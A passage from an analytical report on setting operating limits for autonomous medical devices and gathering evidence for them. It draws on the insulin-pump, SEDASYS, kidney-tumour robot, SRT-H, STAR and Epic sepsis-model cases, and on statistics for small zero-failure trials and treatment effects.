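This is good evidence that the system controls glucose better than the patient can with the same kind of equipment. It applies to the people the trial enrolled, who were at least 14 years old, and to a system with a working sensor. Six months with 112 patients is also too little to show much about rare failures.

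FDA sets special controls, which are requirements that every program of this type must meet. They include clinical data from the intended users and measures that keep treatment safe when the program loses contact with the sensor or the pump, and when contact returns. A lost signal is the easier failure to plan for because the program can detect it.

### A glucose reading that is wrong but looks valid

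A sensor can also keep sending false readings. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States. Internal tests had found that some could give incorrect low glucose readings. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about half of the sensors had already been used or had expired.

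Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and of seven deaths, all outside the United States. It described these as "potentially associated" with the fault. An FDA alert gives the same totals as of 14 November, as 736 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue". The figures come from reports to the company, so they do not establish that the sensors caused each injury, and they would miss any harm that nobody connected to a sensor. Dividing 736 by 3 million would not give an injury rate, because the injuries are worldwide and the 3 million sensors are only those in the United States.

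The company's notice concerns decisions that patients make themselves. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, which raises glucose that was never low. The notice does not mention automated pumps, and the reported injuries are not evidence about them. But a pump that received the same reading would suspend insulin, because that is the correct response to low glucose, and it would do so faster than a patient would. Suspension protects patients on most nights, but in this case it would withhold insulin they needed.

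A check for missing or noisy data would not catch this, because the reading arrives on time and is at a level that patients with diabetes often reach. The envelope can still limit the harm by requiring other evidence. If glucose still appears low after a couple of hours without insulin, the sensor may be wrong, and the pump could prompt the patient for a finger-prick test before it extends the suspension. Abbott tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor does not match their symptoms or expectations. That is sound advice for people who are awake, but a sleeping patient cannot notice a mismatch, so the envelope should also limit how long insulin may stay off overnight without an alarm.

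The fault also affects which components are acceptable. FDA's 2023 guidance notes that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough inside a closed loop. It recommends that makers study recalls and injury reports for any marketed device they build in, and have a process for noticing when a supplier changes a part. Hospitals and clinics need a similar process. An envelope that names an approved model of sensor should also specify who checks for corrections and how quickly they withdraw an affected batch.

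### The SEDASYS sedation machine

SEDASYS, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave the fast-acting sedative propofol to patients having a camera examination of the bowel or upper gut. Propofol's US label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia, because a patient who receives slightly too much can stop breathing. The machine was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give it instead.

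The table sets out the envelope that FDA finally approved, as FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes it.

| Part of the envelope | SEDASYS |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who are healthy or have mild disease (classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale). Exclusions include pregnancy, a full stomach, and allergy to eggs, soy or either of two drugs |
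| Task | Minimal to moderate sedation, with propofol only, for the two camera examinations |
| Input | Oxygen level, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, and whether the patient squeezes a handset when prompted. A clinician answers for a patient who cannot use the handset |
| Limits on action | A first maintenance rate of at most 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, three minutes between rate increases, 90 seconds between extra doses |
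| Staff and equipment | A trained team member with no other job during the procedure, an anaesthesia professional on site, and a working oxygen supply |
| Exit monitor | A yellow alarm for early trouble, such as oxygen saturation of 92%, and a red alarm for worse |
| Fallback state | Yellow: pause the drug, then resume at a lower rate. Red, for low oxygen or stopped breathing: stop the drug until a clinician restarts it |

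The yellow alarm works as a soft limit and the red alarm as a hard one. Some rules are built into the machine, so no one has to remember them. For example, it will not deliver propofol without oxygen.

The main trial, in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to SEDASYS or to the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave by hand. Its main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen fell below 90%. Among patients having a colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with the machine and 98.8 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Patients having upper-gut procedures also did better with the machine (38.6 against 60.2), but that difference could be due to chance.

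Twelve of the 496 patients sedated with SEDASYS became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 in the comparison group. If SEDASYS made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance a little under one time in ten, so the trial does not firmly show that the machine was worse. None of the SEDASYS patients died or were admitted to hospital, and the one patient who needed ventilation with a bag and mask was in the comparison group.

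An expert panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to approve the machine with conditions, but FDA refused approval in a letter dated 26 February 2010 (Federal Register, 2011). FDA said the episodes of deep sedation did not support letting a new group of staff give the drug. The company had proposed training for these staff, but no study had tested whether people who took it could rescue a patient.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) welcomed the refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists its objections, including that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The society's members stood to lose work to the machine, but they were right on this point, because SEDASYS could stop the drug and raise the oxygen but could not open a blocked airway.

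FDA and the company solved this problem with the staffing limit. The company withdrew its appeal in 2011, and FDA approved the machine on 3 May 2013 on the condition that an anaesthesia professional was "immediately available". FDA defined this as being on site and able to respond to an emergency, and expected the company to write the requirement into its contract with every facility. The approval also required training from an independent third party.

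The approval set out how the limits could be loosened. One required study of 866 patients would test whether trained users responded to alarms, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. Another, of 7,430 patients, would measure how often an anaesthesia professional had to step in, and two such cases would keep it in place. FDA now lists both studies as terminated. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016 after weak sales.

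The restriction probably contributed to those sales, though prices, habits and rival services may have mattered as much. Clinics bought the machine largely to avoid needing an anaesthetist, and the restriction required one in the building. This does not mean the restriction was a mistake. On the evidence FDA had in 2013, the machine did well at routine sedation, but nobody had shown that its users could manage the rare patient who became too deeply sedated. Still, a staffing requirement can remove the reason for buying a system, and a company that expects to earn little from the system has less reason to finish the studies that might get the requirement lifted.

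### A robot that cuts out kidney tumours

The sedation machine's alarms could warn people while there was still time to help. A robot that removes cancer may give no such warning, because a cut into the tumour may not be discovered until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) therefore set most of their limits to apply before the robot cuts.

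The robot has two arms. One carries a depth camera and an electrosurgical needle, which cuts with an electric current, and the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup. Before each cut, the camera captures the visible surface of the kidney. A neural network, trained on thousands of simulated cuts to a model of that kidney, infers where the hidden tumour lies. The robot plans a path that leaves 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour, and a human supervisor approves or rejects the plan.

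The team tested it on hydrogel kidneys moulded from four patients' scans. In eight operations the robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour without cutting into it. The supervisor rejected 20 plans, eight of them in a single operation, mostly because misleading camera data had caused errors in the network's output. The suction cup also lost its grip three times, and someone reattached it by hand. Because the results depended on the supervisor as well as the robot, an envelope based on them has to include the supervisor.

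Kilmer and colleagues built four layers of protection.

- The supervisor approves every cutting plan before the cutting arm moves. They call this the principal safeguard against an unintended cut.
- Software caps the tool's speed at 2 mm per second while it is in tissue, 5 mm per second close to tissue, and 60 mm per second in open space.
- The supervisor can shut down the motion software, and the controller of the cutting arm responds within 0.002 seconds.
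- An assistant holds a control that makes the arms ignore the computer and stay where they are, and can unplug the needle's power supply.

#### How long the supervisor has

The speed cap determines how much time a person has to react. If the tool heads straight for the tumour, the time before it arrives is the thickness of the remaining tissue divided by the speed:

*t* = *m* / *v*

With a 6 mm margin and a speed of 2 mm per second, *t* is 6 / 2 = 3 seconds. Doubling the speed to 4 mm per second halves *t* to 1.5 seconds.

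But the margin is not always the full 6 mm. The team measured its thinnest point in each operation, and the average was 2.17 mm. The table gives the time available at both distances.

| Tool speed | Time to cross 6 mm | Time to cross 2.17 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s (the cap in tissue) | 3.0 s | 1.1 s |
| 4 mm/s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 mm/s (the cap near tissue) | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 60 mm/s (the cap in open space) | 0.1 s | Under 0.1 s |

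Whoever writes the envelope can rearrange the formula to set a speed limit. If a supervisor needs *r* seconds to notice an error and stop the arm, the speed must not exceed *m* / *r*, where *m* is the margin. If *r* is two seconds, a 6 mm margin allows 3 mm per second, while a 2.17 mm margin allows only about 1.1 mm per second, which is slower than this robot's cap. The machine's own delay hardly matters, because the tool moves only 0.004 mm in 0.002 seconds. Nearly all the delay comes from the supervisor, whose reactions and attention vary.

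A wider margin would give the supervisor more time, but the robot would remove more healthy kidney. It removed more than twice as much as a surgeon who operated on the same four models (about 11,600 cubic millimetres on average, against 5,200). The surgeon also avoided every tumour, but came within 1 mm of each one. Kilmer and colleagues plan to look for a margin that spares more kidney. At the same speed, a 3 mm margin would reduce the supervisor's time to 1.5 seconds.

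#### When watching does not help

The window is useful only if the supervisor can see the error. Kilmer and colleagues also tested a version of the robot that scanned the kidney once, at the start, and then assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the suction cup, but the tissue stretched. The robot cut into the tumour in three of four attempts. The supervisor halted only the fourth, because the needle had come too close to the suction cup. All four attempts had the same speed caps and a human supervisor, but a supervisor cannot tell from outside that a cut is heading into a hidden tumour.

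Four attempts is a small number, but the failures have a clear physical cause, and the version that rescanned before every cut had no failures in eight attempts. A fresh scan before each deep cut is therefore an essential part of this robot's operating envelope. The three-second window protects against visible mistakes, such as an arm moving the wrong way.

### How envelopes fail

#### Vague limits

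A vague limit leaves the decision to whoever is busiest. For SEDASYS, the expert panel wanted a maximum age of 70, which anyone can check from a date of birth. FDA and the company used the anaesthetists' health classes instead. These may predict risk better than age does, but two doctors can put the same patient in different classes. The main trial excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more or diagnosed sleep apnoea, and neither exclusion appears among the indications or contraindications in FDA's summary. Unless the label's separate warnings covered these exclusions, a doctor could have put a heavy but otherwise healthy patient in class II and sedated them, even though the trial had excluded such patients.

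Even "on site" is too loose, because an anaesthetist halfway through an operation two floors away is on site but cannot leave her patient. A better limit would set a maximum time to reach the bedside and require that the anaesthetist have no other patient under anaesthesia.

#### Conditions the machine cannot sense

The tumour robot works from a scan taken before surgery, and Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot allow for changes in the tumour's size or shape since then. If the tumour had changed, the robot would cut a margin around its old outline, and no onboard monitor would detect the error. The envelope therefore needs another safeguard, such as a maximum age for the scan or an ultrasound check just before the first cut.

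Bleeding is a larger gap. The hydrogel kidneys contained no blood, and the robot has no routine for controlling a bleed. Until someone tests it on tissue that bleeds, it is validated only for open operations on hydrogel models of kidneys with a partly protruding tumour, with a supervisor approving each cut. That validation does not justify authorising it to act on a patient.

#### A fallback that is itself dangerous

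As with the insulin pump, stopping can be the wrong fallback. The SEDASYS sedation machine stopped the drug when a patient's oxygen fell or breathing ceased, but when blood pressure dropped, it sounded a red alarm and left the decision to the doctor. Low blood pressure can come from a reflex that the examination sets off, and FDA notes that cutting the sedative may then be inappropriate.

On the tumour robot, stopping the arm and cutting the power are separate actions, because the software does not control the electrosurgical unit. If the supervisor halts the arm during a cut, the needle stays in the tissue with the current on and could keep burning that spot until the assistant unplugs the unit. Kilmer and colleagues report no emergency disconnections, so the tests did not show how well two people coordinate the two actions. In an operating theatre, a single control should stop the arm and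 cut the power.

Any fallback should be judged as if it started at the worst possible moment and lasted longer than planned. For example, holding still is safe for a robotic arm above the patient's body but may not be safe for a needle inside it.

#### Use outside the limits

People also exceed clear limits, often because the machine's design allows it. A clinician using SEDASYS could press a button for an extra dose of propofol. In the trial, clinicians did so in 267 of 347 colonoscopies, and these doses made up about 27% of the drug the patients received. FDA notes that only the 90-second wait could block an extra dose. The machine would give one to a patient who had stopped breathing or no longer responded, sometimes after an on-screen warning. It therefore limited its own dosing more strictly than the extra doses, which were the most likely to go wrong.

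The button can be useful when a doctor knows that an alarm is false, perhaps because a sensor has slipped off, or when a patient wakes in pain halfway through an examination and needs help quickly. But the reason to press it is weakest when the patient is not breathing, and an envelope could block it in that state while leaving it available in others.

Practice can also drift without anyone overriding anything. For example, a clinic may start a list before the anaesthetist arrives, or use up an old box of sensors. The University of York guide recommends describing how staff actually deliver care before deciding what the system may do, and rehearsing handovers where they will happen. A rehearsal can reveal practical problems, such as a power cable nobody can reach, before they affect a patient.

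If a machine can check a limit, it should not start outside that limit, just as SEDASYS would not start without oxygen. A named person has to check the other limits, and the envelope should give that person the authority to stop the procedure.

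## Gathering evidence that the system works within its limits

After a hospital writes an operating envelope, someone has to show that the system performs acceptably inside it. The system counts as validated only after this has been shown, and only for that envelope. Developers usually gather the evidence in stages, starting in settings where a failure harms no one.

### The order of tests

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
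|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which of many designs fail badly | Whether real tissue behaves like the simulated kind |
| Phantom (an artificial body part) | Accuracy against a known target | How the system copes with bleeding and varied tissue |
| Animal tissue outside the body | Handling of real organs, which differ from one another | The effects of breathing and blood flow, or how wounds heal |
| Live animal | Performance on tissue that moves and bleeds, and early recovery | Performance on human anatomy and disease |
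| Silent running beside clinicians | How the system's choices compare with clinicians' choices for real patients | What would have happened if the system had acted |
| First patients | Obvious hazards, and whether staff can supervise the system | Rare harms, or whether patients do better than usual |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better than with usual care | Very rare harms, or results in hospitals unlike those in the trial |

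The stages of testing with patients roughly follow IDEAL, a framework for surgical innovation that McCulloch and colleagues (2009) set out in *No surgical innovation without evaluation*. The letters stand for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A surgeon first tries the procedure on a handful of patients, then refines it on a few dozen while reporting each change. Exploration brings in more surgeons and hospitals, partly to measure how long people take to learn the procedure. Assessment usually means a randomised trial, and long-term study uses registries to look for late or rare harm. Later versions add a preclinical stage at the start.

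The framework expects a procedure to change early on, which matters for a robot that learns. If a company retrains its robot after the twentieth patient, the first 20 operations tested an earlier version. They may still show that the staff can use the robot, but they provide little evidence of how often the new version fails.

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how users responded to its output, and what errors occurred. The guideline covers software that supports a clinician's decision, so it applies only loosely to an autonomous robot. Following it also makes a study's report more complete but doesn't make up for a small sample, such as six patients.

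Silent running is usually the last test before a system first acts on patients. The software receives live data and computes what it would do, but clinicians don't see the output. Researchers later compare it with what the clinicians did. This works well for single decisions, such as whether to sound an alarm, but less well for a sequence of actions. During an operation, each new image shows the result of the surgeon's cuts, so researchers never see how the robot would handle the results of its own mistakes.

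### Simulation and phantoms

Simulation lets a team reject bad designs without testing them on animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among 31 designs for a robot that removes the appendix. They ran 16 simulated attempts with each design.

Yee and colleagues found that it can be misleading to judge a robot by how closely its output matches a surgeon's recorded movements, which is a common shortcut. As they retrained more layers of the network that processes images, the robot's average error against the recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Small errors add up when each movement determines what the robot sees next. A comparison with recordings misses this because the recording always continues from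 the surgeon's position.

Simulators can overestimate or underestimate how well a robot will perform. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that generates video of what a surgical robot would see after each movement. On four tabletop suturing tasks, simulated success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher than real ones. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the team left failed attempts out of the simulator's training data, the gap grew to about 33 points. The appendix robot's simulator, by contrast, overestimated how often the chosen design would strain against the port. This happened in 19% of simulated attempts but never in about 18 minutes of operation on a rabbit cadaver. Simulation can therefore help to rank designs, but a hospital should not accept a simulated success rate as an estimate of the real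 one.

Tests on phantoms, which are artificial body parts, use real contact instead of simulated physics. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a bone-cutting robot on an artificial knee and reported an average success rate of 86% over seven trials. The success criterion averaged the error over six cut surfaces, so a trial could pass with one badly placed cut if the other five were accurate. A surgeon fitting an implant would want an error limit for each surface.

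A robot's performance sometimes drops only slightly between a phantom and animal tissue. In *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025), a robot picked up a needle in 65% of attempts on a pig's stomach, compared with 70% on a phantom. It succeeded only 55% of the time when grasping the stomach tissue itself, a weakness that a needle test on a phantom would not have revealed.

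### SRT-H: eight gallbladders outside the body

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on animal tissue. The system controlled a da Vinci robot through the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal and succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which it had seen in training.

The system learned by imitating more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total, described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded the demonstrations. To reuse each organ, they mostly closed non-locking clips and stopped the scissors short of cutting. They also started some recordings from deliberate mistakes, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated the recovery.

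SRT-H has two levels, both neural networks:

- The high-level planner looks at the last five camera frames every three seconds. It produces an instruction in words for the next task, such as placing the second clip, along with a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether a correction is needed.
- The low-level controller receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It combines that instruction with the camera images to produce about two seconds of movement.

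The phase has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other tube, returning to a set position after each clip or cut. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, the planner chose the right task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70% of the time.

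The robot could still finish because it had several chances to correct most errors. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches around both tubes before the planner redirects it to one. This is an advance over robots that follow a fixed plan. But a correction helps only before the clip locks or the scissors close, so it matters when each of those errors occurs.

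ZME Science's title overstates what the robot did. People reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. More importantly, Hansen and colleagues explain that people prepared the training organs by clearing away the surrounding tissue until both tubes were plainly visible. The team also excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. That figure applies to the dataset, and the eight test organs may have been selected differently. Still, a surgeon is most likely to mistake the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct during the dissection or when the anatomy is unusual, so the robot's task began after most of that risk had passed.

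The team also compared the robot with an expert surgeon on the same tissue, using instruments altered so they would not clip or cut. The robot moved less, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. Neither result shows whether the robot or the surgeon would have injured fewer patients.

### STAR: joining bowel in live pigs

Tissue on a bench doesn't breathe or bleed, so tests on it leave out some of the difficulties of operating on a living body. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists such difficulties, including movement from breathing and digestion, tissue that deforms, and neighbouring organs with similar textures. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues addressed some of these problems in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022) with the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two ends of bowel together. Evenly placed stitches matter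 because a leak from the join can kill the patient.

STAR relies more on engineering and less on imitation than SRT-H. Its endoscope combines three-dimensional imaging with near-infrared light, which picks out markers on the bowel. The software tracks the markers, plans the stitches across the surface and places them, which is Level 3 autonomy.

STAR was compared with surgeons mostly on tissue outside the body. The study's preprint, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021), reports that STAR was more consistent and accurate on that tissue than expert surgeons, including those using a robot, and describes the quality of its joins in living pigs as remarkable. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, gives the number of live pigs as four but combines the two results, implying that the robot outperformed the experts in those animals. Results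 from four pigs could show that the robot can join living bowel, but not that its joins leak less often than a surgeon's.

*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that, in the live animals, STAR placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt and had 0.34 "hesitancies" per stitch, so about one stitch in three needed another try. This is the best available indication of how much help the robot needed, but it counts retries, not interventions by people. A hospital would need separate counts of each, because a robot that retries on its own places different demands on staff from one that waits for a person to reposition the needle.

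### Live-animal tests since STAR

The 2026 thoracic review still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgery. The most relevant new result comes from an appendix robot that Yee and colleagues reported in September 2026. They trained it on 849 demonstrations a surgeon performed on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, then let it operate on four other live rabbits.

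The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it took between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp and lift the appendix, close on the tissue and cut it with electric current, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, the software that protects the arm's joints stopped the robot at the start, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the arm's controller, not the learned policy. That distinction helps engineers, but a patient's operation would depend on the whole system, so a hospital should count the stop as a failure to complete.

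The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The team had built a program to recognise the phase from video and ran it without letting it control the robot, much as in a silent trial. Its predictions matched the surgeon's choices only 24.6% of the time, probably because the endoscope differed from the one used in the training recordings. If the robot had relied on these predictions, it might have tried to cut before lifting the appendix. Training on cadavers did not remove the need for live data. With the full set of live recordings, a policy first trained on cadavers passed the same checks as one that was not.

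Other live tests involve gentler actions. In *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026), a robot guided a thin catheter into pigs' ducts in 223 seconds on average, compared with 253 for a human operator. However, all 22 attempts came from two animals, and nobody examined the tissue for later damage. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) tested a robot that holds the camera, in one pig. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* had a robot manage the view throughout complete operations in living subjects. The view was better and the reported workload lower than with a human assistant. Camera control needs less evidence than cutting because a badly aimed camera is usually obvious at once and easy to correct.

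### What a run without failures can show

Eight successes in eight attempts sounds like a failure rate of zero. To see what it rules out, suppose that the robot fails in a fraction *f* of operations and that each operation is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is large, a clean run is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

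(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 8 this gives 31%. A robot that failed in 30% of operations would have about a 6% chance of passing the SRT-H test.

| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 998 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. With one failure in the series, the team would need many more cases, about 1,580, to put the bound at 0.3%.

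Human surgeons' injury rate provides a benchmark for robots. *Intraoperative Cholangiography and Risk of Common Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* (Flum et al., 2003) found 7,911 injuries to the main bile duct among about 1.57 million US Medicare patients, a rate of 0.5%. Pucher et al. (2018) pooled later studies of keyhole surgery and put the rate between 0.32% and 0.52%. Showing that a robot does no worse than the lower figure would take about 1,000 consecutive operations without an injury, 125 times as many as in the SRT-H test.

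Even then, the two rates can be compared only if they count the same event. The SRT-H test counted any task the robot could not complete as a failure, and most such failures would not injure a patient. The test could also understate the risk of the injury that Flum and colleagues counted, because people had already exposed the tubes, leaving the robot little opportunity to cause it.

Counting tasks instead of operations does not lower the bound on the failure rate for a whole operation. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight organs, or 136 in a row, and the formula then gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But a patient needs all 17 tasks to succeed. If each fails 2.2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.978^17, or 31%, which is the same bound that counting eight operations gives.

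### Many attempts in a few animals

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but repeated attempts on one organ are not. They share its anatomy and stiffness, and often the same lighting and camera position, so a robot that copes with an organ once will probably cope with it again.

*EndoRSI* (2026) tested a robot that steers an endoscope through the windpipe, with 231 attempts in six pig windpipes. The analysis correctly treats each windpipe as the independent unit and the attempts within it as technical repetitions.

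A standard correction shows how much the difference matters. If a study makes *N* attempts, with *m* in each specimen, the number of independent attempts they are worth is roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how alike the attempts within a specimen are, from 0 (no more than attempts in different specimens) to 1 (identical). Each method in *EndoRSI* made seven attempts in each of three windpipes in a cohort, or 21 in all. Suppose that one had never failed. The table shows what its clean record would be worth.

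| Similarity within a windpipe (*ρ*) | Attempts it is worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | About 5 | About 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Researchers rarely know *ρ* in advance, and three specimens are too few to estimate it well, so it is safer to use the number of specimens as the sample size. The kidney-tumour robot's eight resections then count as closer to four, because the team moulded its models from four patients' scans. In studies of patients, the same reasoning applies to hospitals and surgeons. A thousand operations by one enthusiastic team would be weaker evidence of how the system would perform at the next hospital than a thousand spread over twenty teams.

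### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also pass its tests and then fail somewhere new. The best-documented case involves software that only gave advice. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

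*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic's own documents reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays.

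Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the threshold to their own patients. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the 63%, which does not depend on the threshold. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, the health news site STAT reported that October. The 2021 figures describe the older version.

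Later work suggests that the model had looked better than it was partly because it picked up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that its accuracy fell close to chance when measured using only the scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. A system that relies on such signs would warn doctors late, and it would perform worse if it were meant to act without a clinician, because the signs would not be in the record at all.

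The appendix robot's trouble with a new endoscope is the same kind of failure on a smaller scale. A hospital can guard against both failures by running the system silently on its own patients, with its own equipment, and setting the pass mark before seeing the results.

### Comparing a robot with surgeons

A fair trial compares the robot and all the staff it needs, including the person who approves its plans and the assistant who loads its clips, with a surgeon and the usual team. If staff have to take over from the robot partway through an operation, that operation still counts in the robot's group. Otherwise, the robot's worst cases would be left out of its results and counted with the surgeons' cases.

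Both groups must also treat the same kinds of patients. If a team excludes unusual anatomy, it has to do so before randomising patients, and its result then applies only to patients with ordinary anatomy. The surgeons should be typical of those who would otherwise operate, and they should use instruments they know well. *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses* (Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2023) used a randomised crossover in live animals to compare two ways of joining bowel. In a crossover, each participant uses both methods in random order, so differences in participants' skill largely cancel out. A surgeon and an autonomous robot cannot swap methods in this way, but a trial can still randomise the animals or patients and hide the method from whoever judges the results.

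Those results should include leaks, injuries, repeat operations and deaths. Smooth movement and even stitches are worth measuring in early studies because they can be measured in every operation, whereas injuries are rare. But these measures only suggest that patients will benefit, and a trial must test whether they do. A trial needs many patients to detect a change in rare events. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in bile duct injuries from 0.5% to 0.25%, it would need about 9,400 patients in each group.

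Developers can reasonably reply that no useful robot would meet such a demand. Nobody asks a new surgeon to perform 1,000 perfect operations before treating her first patient. The zero-failure test would also reject many good robots. A robot that injured one patient in 1,000, a third of the best human rate above, would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. While that robot was kept out of use, surgeons would go on injuring patients at the existing rate.

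The history of this operation is a reason not to drop the demand altogether. Surgeons adopted keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990, before any large trial, and bile duct injuries became more common than in open surgery. The number of cases required should depend on how much the robot may do alone. If a robot proposes where to clip and a surgeon confirms the duct each time, an injury requires both a wrong proposal and a surgeon who misses it. Three hundred operations without a wrong proposal would put the rate of wrong proposals below 1%, and if surgeons catch at least nine in ten of them, injuries from this cause should stay below about 0.1%.

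The second figure needs separate evidence from tests in which the robot is programmed to propose the wrong duct on a simulator or phantom. It also applies only when the surgeon can see the mistake, which isn't possible with a tumour hidden inside a kidney. When the surgeon can see it, a few hundred cases can justify supervised use, well short of the thousand needed for the robot to cut alone. Supervised operations can supply those thousand cases, provided the hospital records each proposal that a surgeon rejected and counts it as a failure.

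## Testing whether a prediction shows that treatment will help

A system can carry out an action perfectly without helping the patient. A robot might remove 1,000 gallbladders without causing an injury, even though some of those patients would have been just as well off without surgery. Developers often decide whom to treat using a risk prediction, which estimates what will happen to a patient under the care that similar patients have usually received. That estimate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to who will benefit from treatment.

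Suppose that a treatment lowers two patients' risk of dying within a year, but by different amounts.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Reduction | Deaths prevented per 100 such patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 38% | 2 percentage points | 2 |
| Patient B | 10% | 4% | 6 percentage points | 6 |

A system that ranks patients by risk treats A first, although B gains three times as much.

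Ranking by risk works better when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it removed a quarter of the risk, A would gain 10 points and B only 2.5. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives cholesterol-lowering drugs as an example where high-risk patients probably gain most. But only studies of the drug can show this, because the risk model contains no information about the drug.

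The predicted risk also depends on how doctors treated patients in the past. If they had been treating nine in ten patients like B, the records would show a death rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10%, or 4.6%. A model trained on those records would classify B as low-risk. If a system then withheld the treatment from low-risk patients, B's risk would rise to 10%.

### Defining the treatment effect

Statisticians define a treatment effect by giving each patient two possible outcomes, *Y*₁ with the treatment and *Y*₀ without it. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the effect on one patient is

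*Y*₁ − *Y*₀

A value of −1 means that the treatment saves the patient's life, +1 means that it kills them, and 0 means that it makes no difference. Since a patient either has the treatment or does not, nobody ever observes both outcomes. Researchers therefore estimate an average effect for patients who share some features *x*, such as age and blood pressure:

*τ*(*x*) = E[*Y*₁ | *X* = *x*] − E[*Y*₀ | *X* = *x*]

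An ordinary risk model estimates a different quantity, E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], which is the average outcome *Y* among patients with *X* = *x* after doctors had treated some of them and not others.

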